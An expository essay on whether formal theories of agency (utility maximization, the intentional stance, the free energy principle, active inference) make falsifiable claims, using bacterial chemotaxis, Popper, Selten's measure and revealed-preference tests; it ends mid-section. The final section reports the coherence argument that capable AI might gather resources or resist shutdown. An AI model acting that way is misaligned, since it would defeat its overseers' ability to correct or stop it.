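# Formal theories of agency: when they make falsifiable claims and when they only redescribe

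## What separates a falsifiable claim from a redescription?

A theory of agency is an account of what makes something an agent, meaning a system whose behaviour makes sense in terms of what it is trying to bring about. Philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have proposed such theories, several of them mathematical. Utility theory, which comes largely from economics, treats an agent as a system that picks the actions leading to the outcomes it ranks highest. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an agent is anything whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the thesis that an observer can describe any system that persists and keeps a statistical boundary as minimizing variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising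 the system's sensory input is under a model of what causes it. Active inference is a family of models, built on related mathematics, in which an agent scores possible plans by how well their expected results match its preferences and by how much it expects to learn from them.

Researchers apply these theories to people, animals, single cells and computer programs. This breadth is much of their appeal, but critics have long complained that a description that fits everything gives no information about anything in particular. The complaint is fair to only some versions of each theory. We can identify those versions with a few tools from the philosophy of science, using a bacterium as a convenient test case.

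### One bacterium, four vocabularies

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. In a uniform fluid, a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025). The pattern changes if an attractive chemical is more concentrated in one place than in another. The cell is too small to sense a difference between its two ends, so it compares the concentration it met recently with the one it met a little earlier. It tends to keep running if the level has been rising and to tumble sooner if the level has been falling. After many runs and tumbles, cells gather where the chemical is concentrated.

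That description mentions no goals. Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2025), in *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning*, describe a simplified version of the behaviour in terms of costs. Their simulated agent moves along a line and can either keep its direction or reverse. Keeping its direction costs 0 if the concentration has been rising or steady and 1 if it has been falling, and the costs of reversing are the opposite. A cost is a utility with its sign flipped, and a utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The agent uses these costs to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. In these terms, the agent keeps swimming up the gradient because turning back would cost more.

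Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the cell wants food, believes food is ahead, and so keeps going. In the terms of the free energy principle, the cell survives only in a narrow range of conditions, and its movements keep its sensory input close to what is probable for a cell of its kind. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) gives a worked example of active inference, in which an agent lives in a small circular world with a chemical source at one point. The agent has a one-bit sensor, which fires more often where the chemical is denser, and a one-bit motor, with which it tries to move one way or the other. One probability distribution represents its belief about where it is, another represents where it desires to be, and it acts to bring the two together.

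Each vocabulary could also describe the bacterium if it had fled the chemical instead. A modeller could swap the two costs, so that fleeing minimized cost. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that the cell takes the chemical for poison. The desired position in the circular world could be on the far side from the source, and the conditions in which the cell survives could be those where the chemical is scarce.

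In this report, a *redescription* is a restatement of behaviour in a theory's vocabulary that would have been available whatever the behaviour had been. A redescription can be true and sensible, but its agreement with the behaviour is no evidence for the theory, because some redescription would have fit any behaviour. Pramanik and colleagues chose their costs to be consistent with the known habits of bacteria, so the agent's success in climbing the gradient cannot show that bacteria minimize costs. McGregor and colleagues make the same point about their own equations, which describe any two systems that influence each other. They acknowledge that nothing in the equations is "agentive" and that the theorist assigns the cognitive reading.

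### Content is what a theory rules out

Attempts to separate claims from redescriptions usually start with Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957). As a student in Vienna in 1919, Popper noticed a contrast between Einstein's theory of gravitation and the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so the stars around it should appear shifted slightly outwards during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse and found the shift. The photographs would have refuted the theory if they had shown no shift, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected.

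Freud's and Adler's psychological theories ran no such risk. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that didn't fit both theories. He came to see this as a weakness, though the theories' admirers considered it a great strength. He concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

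A theory's *empirical content* is the set of possible observations that it rules out. The theory is falsifiable if it rules out at least one, even if no one ever finds it false. Content comes in degrees. The statement that bacteria run longer up a gradient than down it rules out equal runs and shorter ones. The statement that they run exactly twice as long rules out every ratio except two, so it has more content and is easier to refute. Some statements can't be ranked this way. A claim about run lengths and a claim about swimming speed rule out different observations, and neither set contains the other.

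If, according to a theory, a cell tumbles at random with a fixed chance per second, a five-minute run without a tumble is extremely unlikely but possible. Strictly speaking, the theory excludes no run, however long. Researchers therefore decide in advance how improbable a set of results must be before they count it against the theory. In that looser sense, probabilistic theories also rule out some results.

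### Auxiliary assumptions

An observation rarely tests a theory by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument early in the twentieth century. The theory that light is a stream of fast particles had led physicists to predict that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment showed the reverse, and most physicists rejected the theory. Duhem replied that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles. The experiment showed that the theory or at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge. In his example, someone who expects to see brick houses on Elm Street and doesn't can give up either the belief about the houses or the belief that this is Elm Street.

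An *auxiliary assumption* is an assumption we must add to a theory before it predicts anything in a given case. Theories of agency need many of them. For example, "the cell maximizes utility" doesn't predict how the cell will move until we specify what it prefers, what it can sense and which movements it can make.

Because testing a theory requires such assumptions, its defenders can respond to a failed prediction by changing an assumption instead of the theory, and this is sometimes the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two classic examples. When Newton's mechanics failed to predict the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in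 1846. When Newton's mechanics also failed to predict Mercury's orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

Both rescues were respectable because each new assumption ruled out further observations. Astronomers could look for an extra planet in the stated place and fail to find it. Popper objected to assumptions that do nothing except save the theory. He wrote that a defender can always produce one, but that doing so lowers the theory's scientific status.

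When behavior seems to contradict a theory of agency, the theory's defenders usually posit a hidden preference, much as astronomers posited hidden planets to explain unexpected orbits. Suppose a cell swims away from food, and an observer who believes it maximizes utility says it must have wanted something else. If the observer says what the cell wanted and where it will therefore go next, the next few minutes will show whether the preference is like Neptune, which was found, or Vulcan, which was not. But no movement can count against the theory if the observer names a new preference after each one.

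### Frameworks, families of models and fitted models

The name of a theory of agency often refers to three different things, and many arguments about whether the theory is falsifiable depend on which one the speaker means. A *framework* is the mathematics or vocabulary people use to build models, along with the theorems that hold in it. A *family of models* adds restrictions to a framework but leaves some parameters free. A *fitted model* has every parameter fixed, typically from data.

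The simulated bacterium illustrates all three. Its framework is reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to raise rewards or lower costs. Reinforcement learning rules out nothing a bacterium might do, because it doesn't specify the situations, actions or costs. Pramanik and colleagues specified these and so defined a family of models. At each time step, their agent carries on with probability p₀. Otherwise it consults its learned costs, except in a fraction ε of those cases, when it acts at random to explore. Another parameter sets how fast it learns.

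The family makes a testable prediction. In a uniform fluid the agent reverses only when it explores, so its chance of reversing is ε(1 − p₀)/2 per step and its average run lasts 2/(ε(1 − p₀)) steps, or 20/ε steps with p₀ = 0.9, the value they used. Because the chance of reversing is constant, run lengths should very nearly follow an exponential distribution, as they do in real *E. coli* in a uniform fluid. This success is modest, because a cell that tumbled at random at a fixed rate, with no costs and no learning, would show the same distribution. A rival that predicts the same behaviour without ascribing goals or inference to the system is a *baseline model*. Where the baseline does equally well, the model's success is no reason to describe the system in terms of costs.

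The average run of one second is an even weaker test, because ε can be adjusted to fit the measurement. If a time step is a hundredth of a second, one second is 100 steps, and setting ε to 0.2 reproduces it exactly. If the average had been two seconds, setting ε to 0.1 would have worked as well.

The model makes a falsifiable prediction once its parameters are fixed. Suppose p₀ stays at 0.9 and ε at 0.2 when the agent moves into a gradient. In the simplified account that Pramanik and colleagues use to explain their simulations, the chance of reversing at each step is (1 − p₀)ε/2 = 0.01 on the way up and (1 − p₀)(1 − ε/2) = 0.09 on the way down. The agent should therefore be nine times as likely to reverse at each downhill step as at each uphill one, and observations under a microscope could show that this is wrong.

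The uphill figure, 0.01, is also the figure for a uniform fluid, so climbing should not lengthen the agent's runs. This looks wrong, because real cells do extend their runs when they climb. Pramanik and colleagues took the bacterium as inspiration for studying which learning strategies work best in which surroundings, so the mismatch is no criticism of their work. The two figures are equal for all values of ε and p₀, so refitting won't help, and the problem belongs to the whole family of models, at least in its simplified form. A modeller could fix it by changing what the agent does when the concentration is steady. Reinforcement learning itself would be unaffected, as it would be by any result.

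Objections can likewise apply to a specific model but not to the theory behind it. In one proposal for how a brain might carry out active inference, the mismatch between the expected and felt position of a limb becomes the signal that moves the limb. McGregor and colleagues object that a general theory has to cover creatures without limbs, and they ask what the equivalent would be in a bacterium or a swarm of bees. Their own agent doesn't use this mechanism, and instead chooses actions using a model of how they affect all its sensory input. The objection therefore counts against one neural model, but not against the mathematics of active inference.

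### What an empty framework is good for

Friston has defended the free energy principle in roughly this way. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which compares the principle with a theory of consciousness, reports the complaint that active inference makes predictions too close to those of other theories to count as falsifiable. It also reports Friston's observation that the free energy principle is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. This seems right about frameworks, since nobody tests calculus by experiment. But anyone who relies on this defence can no longer cite the principle's fit with cells and brains as evidence for it, because a framework of that kind would have fitted them however they behaved.

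A framework can still be useful by letting people ask questions they could not have asked before. The language of costs and exploration allowed Pramanik and colleagues to ask how much an agent should explore. They found that an agent starting near the lower of two attractant peaks fails to settle near the higher one, even after a long time, unless its exploration and learning rates lie within a certain range. Popper, despite his reputation, saw value in untestable ideas. He did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen important things, which might one day become part of a testable psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he accepted that unscientific theories can be enlightening.

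The claim that a system has a model is warranted, and more than a convenient description, when it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) applies this rule to the Watt governor, a mechanical regulator that steadies the speed of a steam engine. An observer can describe even this device as performing inference. On the paper's account, though, the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its surroundings in an observer's eyes, which is a much weaker claim than that it *has* a model it uses. The rule is easy to extend to preferences, beliefs and goals.

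### Scoring a theory for what it risks

So far content has been a matter of more and less. The German economist Reinhard Selten put a number on it, for theories that predict only that the outcome will fall somewhere within a stated set. With a wide enough set such a prediction is almost bound to come true, which is why Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal, writing about predictions of this type, argued that an evaluation should score precision along with error. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examined the measure

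m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory gets right, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows.

The bacterium can face a rising, falling or steady concentration, and for simplicity we can assume that in each case a given cell either tumbles early or does not. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. A theory's score is the fraction of cells that fit it minus its area, which is the fraction of patterns it allows. A theory on which the cell minimizes some cost, with no restriction on the costs, allows all 8 patterns, so every cell fits it and it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A second theory predicts that cells tumble early when the concentration is falling and do not when it is rising, and leaves the steady case open. It allows 2 of the 8 patterns, an area of 0.25. It scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if every cell fits, 0.25 if half do,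 and −0.25 if none do, which is lower than the first theory's score.

Selten compared the difference r − a with two other formulas. The first, the ratio r/a, gives a score of 4 both to a theory that allows 2 of 8 patterns and is always right and to a theory that allows only 1 pattern and is wrong about half the cells. The second, (r − a)/(1 − a), gives the full score of 1 to any theory that is never wrong and rules out at least one pattern, so a theory that rules out one pattern can score the same as a theory that rules out all but one. The difference r − a gives the two theories in each pair different scores. Selten also proved that a set of plausible requirements on such a measure leaves only r − a and formulas that rank theories in the same order.

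Economists have applied Selten's measure to utility maximization, which is a formal theory of agency. When people's purchases pass a test for consistency with maximizing some utility function, it is hard to know whether the theory is good or the test is too easy to pass. In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) ask whether such a result is a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". They applied the measure to survey data that follow the same subjects over time and found that it can radically change conclusions about how well the theory performs.

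The score does depend on which outcomes count as possible. Add a fourth situation to the example, in which the cell is dead, and let the second theory predict that dead cells do not tumble. There are now 16 patterns, of which the theory allows 2, and its score rises from 0.75 to 0.875 on the strength of a prediction that anyone would have made. Selten's number therefore needs a baseline model beside it, to show how much of the score comes from what everyone already knew. (Economists have since developed separate measures of a model's restrictiveness and its completeness.)

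### The questions to put to each theory

The same questions apply to utility maximization, the intentional stance, the free energy principle and active inference. The first is what the theory rules out. If it rules out nothing by itself, the next questions are which auxiliary assumptions would make it rule something out, and whether the interesting predictions come from the theory or from those assumptions. It then matters who supplies the assumptions, and whether they do so before or after seeing the data.

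Popper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A modeller may still set ε using data from cells in a uniform fluid and then predict how the same cells will behave in a gradient. But choosing an assumption in light of the result it is supposed to predict spoils the test.

An explanation of behaviour is circular if its assumptions are inferred from that same behaviour. For example, an observer might infer a cell's preferences from where it swims, then use those preferences to explain its swimming. If the observer instead measures how fast cells grow at each concentration and assumes that they prefer the concentrations at which they grow fastest, the cells' swimming could contradict the claim. Independence is easier to establish for a simulated agent, because the programmers wrote its cost function and anyone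 can read it before the agent acts.

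## Does saying that a system maximizes utility rule anything out?

Without further restrictions, saying that a system maximizes utility rules nothing out. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual version of the theory says that the system maximizes expected utility. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes this as giving each outcome a value, giving it a probability under each available action, and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. An observer who applies this to a bacterium or a shopper can choose both the values and what counts as an outcome, so the theory can fit any behaviour.

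### Utility functions that fit everything

If the observer gives every outcome the same value, all actions tie for best, so whatever the system does is optimal. Computer scientists encountered this flat function in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher tries to recover the rewards an agent was pursuing from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the subject, points out that a reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its rivals by the widest margin. They had to add this rule to exclude the flat function because a flat function is consistent with any behaviour.

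A system that is indifferent to everything hardly seems to be a maximizer, so consider a utility function that expresses a definite preference. It assigns 1 to the complete history that actually occurred, from start to finish, and 0 to every other history. The system has then achieved the best possible result, and AI Impacts notes that the same construction works for any history of behaviour. Under such a function, the cell that swam towards the food counts as preferring exactly that sequence of runs and tumbles, the cell that fled as preferring exactly its own, and a stone on a beach as preferring to lie there. The observer can only write the function down afterwards. It doesn't predict what the system will do next, because any continuation could be part of the history assigned 1.

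Knowing more about the system's behaviour doesn't help, even if the observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes in the current situation and 0 to any other action. An agent that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward will then follow the policy exactly, whatever that policy is.

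### What a fixed ranking rules out

The theory gains content once the utility function, and the set of options it ranks, must stay the same from one choice to the next. Suppose someone has to pick one option from every possible pair in a set of n options, seeing each pair once. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each can go two ways, so 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of choice are possible. If the person has a fixed ranking without ties, it settles every choice. There are n! such rankings, and each produces a different pattern.

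| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that a ranking allows | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

With three options, the two excluded patterns are the cycles, such as apple over pear, pear over quince and quince over apple. No utility function can represent that pattern, since the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. By Selten's measure, the hypothesis can score at most 0.25 with three options but 0.88 with five. (Some writers expect capable agents to lose their cycles, because someone with a cycle would pay a little for each swap and end up back with the first fruit. That is a reason to avoid cycles, which is different from a prediction that nobody will have them.)

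Without the ban on ties, the person could be indifferent among all the options and choose any of them, so a flat utility function would again fit all 8 patterns. An experimenter can test for indifference by adding a small payment to the option the person did not pick and seeing whether the choice changes.

Whether choices look inconsistent also depends on how the experimenter describes the options. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, imagine a man who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and the salad over the stew on hot ones. To an observer who doesn't know about the weather, his preference seems to reverse. If the options are "stew in cold weather", "stew in hot weather" and so on, a single ranking fits all his choices. In another example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a party guest takes an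 apple when the tray holds several apples and several oranges, but takes an orange when only one apple is left. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks x when y is on offer will not pick y when x is on offer. The violation disappears if taking the last apple, and seeming rude, counts as a different option from taking one apple of many.

Any two choices differ in countless ways, so an observer can always remove a violation of consistency by redescribing the choices. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can refute consistency on its own without controlling everything about the surroundings that might matter to the chooser. An observer tests consistency together with an assumption about how the chooser sees the options, and they recognize this as a case of the Duhem-Quine problem.

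That conclusion is logically correct, but some redescriptions are much better than others. If the man's option is described as "stew in cold weather", the ranking predicts that he will choose stew on the next cold day, and he could prove it wrong by ordering salad. Dating the option, as in "stew on 4 March 1999", removes the prediction because that day will not come again. If every option carries its own date, the ranking predicts no more than a utility function that gives 1 to whatever happened.

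Sometimes a utility maximizer should make choices that look inconsistent. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game in which a player chooses strategy *a* from *a*, *b* and *c*, but chooses *b* from *a*, *b* and *d*. Her payoffs have not changed, and she does as well as she can against her opponent both times. But the opponent plays differently when *d* replaces *c*, so *a* and *b* no longer lead to the same results. A consistency test on her strategies would therefore wrongly conclude that she does not maximize utility.

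### Gambles: the axioms and the Allais choices

A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle how someone will choose between gambles. Expected utility theory does, and it rules out much more as a result. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from four conditions on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. For any lotteries L, M and N:

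- Completeness: the chooser prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportions.

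If a chooser's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose average value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the chooser prefers the first. Conversely, if such a function exists, the preferences meet the conditions. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. The chooser need not calculate anything, since the theorem only concerns whether such numbers exist. Coherence here means meeting these four conditions.

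People most famously violate the independence condition. Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to show this in 1953. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller sums and asked 72 people to make two hypothetical choices. The first was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first choice, 82% took the certain 2,400, while 83% took the chance of 2,500 in the second.

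No utility function allows both answers. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Taking the sure sum means that

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). The popular answer to the second problem requires exactly the opposite. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much anyone likes money or dislikes risk, because the utilities could be any numbers at all. This is what a refuted prediction of a theory of agency looks like. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, remarks that many writers consider the expected-utility theorem not only falsifiable but actually falsified.

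A defender can try to save expected utility theory by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who turns down a sure 2,400 and ends up with nothing will feel regret, so "nothing, with regret" might be a worse outcome than plain "nothing", and the two problems would then no longer have the same outcomes. If the defender adds nothing further, this move can excuse any pattern of choices. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden turned regret into a theory that made predictions, including that people will sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such cycles violate transitivity, which expected utility theory requires, so regret theory was a rival to it rather than a way to save it.

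Another response is that the axioms describe how people ought to choose, but people disagree about that too. Armstrong and Mindermann recount a 1974 study of the Allais choices by Paul Slovic and Tversky, in which participants differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

### Shopping baskets: Afriat's theorem and its tests

Economists usually can't offer people every pair of options, but they can record what people buy and at what prices. If a shopper buys one basket when another costs no more, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other basket is strictly cheaper, she must like hers more, provided that she could always have spent the difference on something she valued. This condition rules out a flat utility function, which rates every basket equally and would therefore fit any purchases.

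Suppose two goods have prices of 1 and 2. A shopper buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2), for 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, when (2, 1) would have cost 4. The prices then change to 2 and 1, and she buys (2, 1) for 5 when (1, 2) would have cost 4. Both times she bought the more expensive basket, so a utility function on which more is better could account for both purchases only if it ranked each basket above the other, which is impossible.

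With more purchases, the contradiction may run through a chain of baskets. Nobody should buy A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and then C when A is strictly cheaper. Economists call the ban on all such chains, of whatever length, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved, in slightly different terms, that a finite list of purchases obeys this axiom exactly when some utility function satisfying the proviso fits them all. His proof reduces the question to whether numbers exist that satisfy

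u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. Here x_t is the basket bought at prices p_t, u_t is its utility, and λ_t, which has to be positive, is the value to the shopper of a little more money. In the example, the other basket cost 1 less each time, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

Afriat also showed that if any such function fits the purchases, then a continuous one with diminishing returns does too. Assuming both properties, as textbooks commonly do, therefore doesn't rule out any finite list of purchases that the axiom allows. Mongin also points out that no finite number of observations can contradict continuity.

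Afriat's test can be very easy to pass. Suppose a shopper has 5 to spend on each occasion in the example and spends it all, but picks a random point on each budget line. She contradicts herself only if each purchase falls on the third of its budget line that she could also have afforded on the other occasion, so she fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Almost 90% of people with no preferences at all would therefore pass. If her income rises from 5 to 12 between the two purchases, the budget lines no longer cross and she cannot fail. Economists call the chance that a random shopper will fail the test's power, and Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it this way in 1987.

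In household surveys, incomes often change a good deal while relative prices change only slightly, so almost any pattern of spending would pass the test for utility maximization. This is why Beatty and Crawford's assessment of their survey data changed so much once they accounted for how hard the test was to pass.

Laboratory experimenters can choose budget lines that cross sharply. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had each of 1,182 Dutch adults choose from 25 such budget lines. They scored each person with an index, also due to Afriat, that measures how much an observer would have to shrink the budgets to remove every contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper in the example scores 4/5 = 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 4 out of the 5 she spent. The average in the study was about 0.88, so many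 of these people did not strictly maximize utility, though most were far more consistent than simulated people choosing at random.

William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry found in *GARP for Kids* (2001) that seven-year-olds already chose more consistently than they would have by choosing at random, and that eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as undergraduates. Utility maximization seems to be a good approximation for simple choices between goods, though people's choices could have violated it.

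Choi and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the consistency score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This is evidence from outside the experiment that the score measures something real, perhaps the quality of people's decisions. But a consistent person doesn't necessarily choose well, since someone who always spends her whole budget on the good she enjoys less gets a perfect score.

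### Separating goals from errors

A theory that allows for mistakes must specify which choices are mistakes. Otherwise its defenders can dismiss any contrary evidence as an error, or attribute the error to an unusual goal. Armstrong and Mindermann studied how bad this problem is when an observer knows everything about a person's behaviour. They split the person into a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into a policy π = p(R) and includes her biases and limitations. The planner can be any function from rewards to policies, including one that produces π whatever the reward, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

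Take a student who catches the bus to the library every morning. The natural account is that he wants to study and plans sensibly. But Armstrong and Mindermann's construction also allows these:

- He wants nothing, and his planner puts him on the bus whatever his goals are. In symbols, this is the pair (p_π, 0).
- At every moment he wants only to do what he is about to do, and he grabs the largest immediate reward. This is (p_g, R_π), where R_π is the reward function that pays 1 for following the policy.
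- At every moment he wants to do anything except what he is about to do, and he always picks the action with the smallest immediate reward. This is (−p_g, −R_π).

The natural account can also be reversed, so that he hates studying and plans as badly as possible. All these accounts predict the same behaviour, but they would lead a helper to do very different things. Applying an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

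When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy and takes little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The three strange accounts above are about that simple, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. The mirror image of the natural account is only two minus signs longer than the natural account.

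The natural account is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how large each of a person's biases is, including how a bias varies from case to case. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. That the natural account is more complex is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. The results about the strange accounts also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. Neither caveat does much to help simplicity single out the natural account, because the mirror image is a problem even if the natural account is as simple as possible.

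They conclude that the inference needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Giving the student more time to think and seeing what he does helps to test the assumptions only if we assume that more thinking brings people closer to their goals, which is itself an assumption about the planner.

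Researchers have since tried to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents with systematic biases. Learning the planner sometimes recovered the rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning. They recommended a middle course that uses what psychologists know about human biases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models of rationality before the inferred rewards go wrong. Both papers address which assumptions to make, but inferring rewards from behaviour still requires some.

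### Does it matter that the general claim is empty?

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981, and again in *Principles of Economics* (1992), that criticizing the maximization hypothesis is futile. He thinks the hypothesis, properly stated, is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize." A critic who claims to have found an exception would have to show that the person maximizes nothing at all, and nobody can check every possibility. Boland thinks the hypothesis could be false, so he doesn't regard it as a tautology. He regards it as metaphysical, meaning that economists treat it as beyond question so that they can use it to explain things.

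Mongin replied that a claim can have this form and still be refutable. Standard consumer theory's claim that for every consumer there is some function that represents her preferences has the same form, and three choices that form a cycle can refute it. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a claim that, for every person, some air pollutant they breathed in their first year makes people completely bald by twenty-five. Any thirty-year-old with hair refutes this claim, even though nobody could list all the pollutants.

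Boland accepts in a note that adding assertions about the function, such as that preferences are transitive, may make the hypothesis refutable. So he and Mongin disagree less about logic than about what economists do when a test fails. Boland is right that economists can always look for another function, but he also says that they would compare their models with a rival's to see which fits the data better. This happened with the Allais choices, when Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory, which fitted the choices that expected utility theory could not. Criticism of usable versions of the hypothesis has changed economics, even if criticism of the general hypothesis is futile.

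In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer instead treat utility as a summary of choices that implies nothing about what happens in the brain. They allow that psychology can be useful, as *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a blog post about the essay, notes. But evidence about brains can't refute a theory that is only about choices. In their example, even if drug addicts turned out to buy things consistently, it would be absurd to conclude that addicts' brains have no conflicting systems.

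This version of utility maximization has content because it rules out inconsistent choices. But it can't explain choices, since saying that someone chose the apple because it had the higher utility only repeats that she chose it. A critic writing for Econlib (2006) accepted much of the argument about brains but objected that economists' models also contain assumptions about subjective probabilities, which psychologists can test and sometimes find false. Schipper, another economist, argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, so choice data alone cannot be enough for it.

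In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected to economists' use of a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen. If utility merely summarizes her choices, she can hardly avoid maximizing it as long as they are consistent. Maximizing it is therefore no evidence that she is selfish or well off, since she may have acted against her own interests out of a sense of duty.

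In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen went further and argued that choices can't be consistent or inconsistent by themselves, because they are not statements and so cannot contradict each other. Whether two choices conflict depends on what the person was trying to do. The guest who leaves the last apple is inconsistent if he only wants fruit, but not if he also wants to be polite. An observer could find out which by asking him or by seeing whether he also leaves the last slice of cake.

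## Do coherence arguments predict how capable agents will behave?

People often violate the axioms of expected utility, as the Allais choices show. Some AI safety researchers nonetheless expect advanced AI systems to satisfy them. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, is that someone can lead an agent with incoherent preferences through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. They expect a capable agent to avoid such losses and so come to behave as if it maximizes expected utility. It would then pursue its goals consistently and, if those goals differed from ours, dangerously, for example by gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

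Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) defends the first part of this argument. Yudkowsky argues that an agent either can be viewed as having consistent utilities or is following a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy would do better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that humans probably couldn't spot the remaining lapses of a much more capable machine, so it would look coherent to us.

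### A money pump

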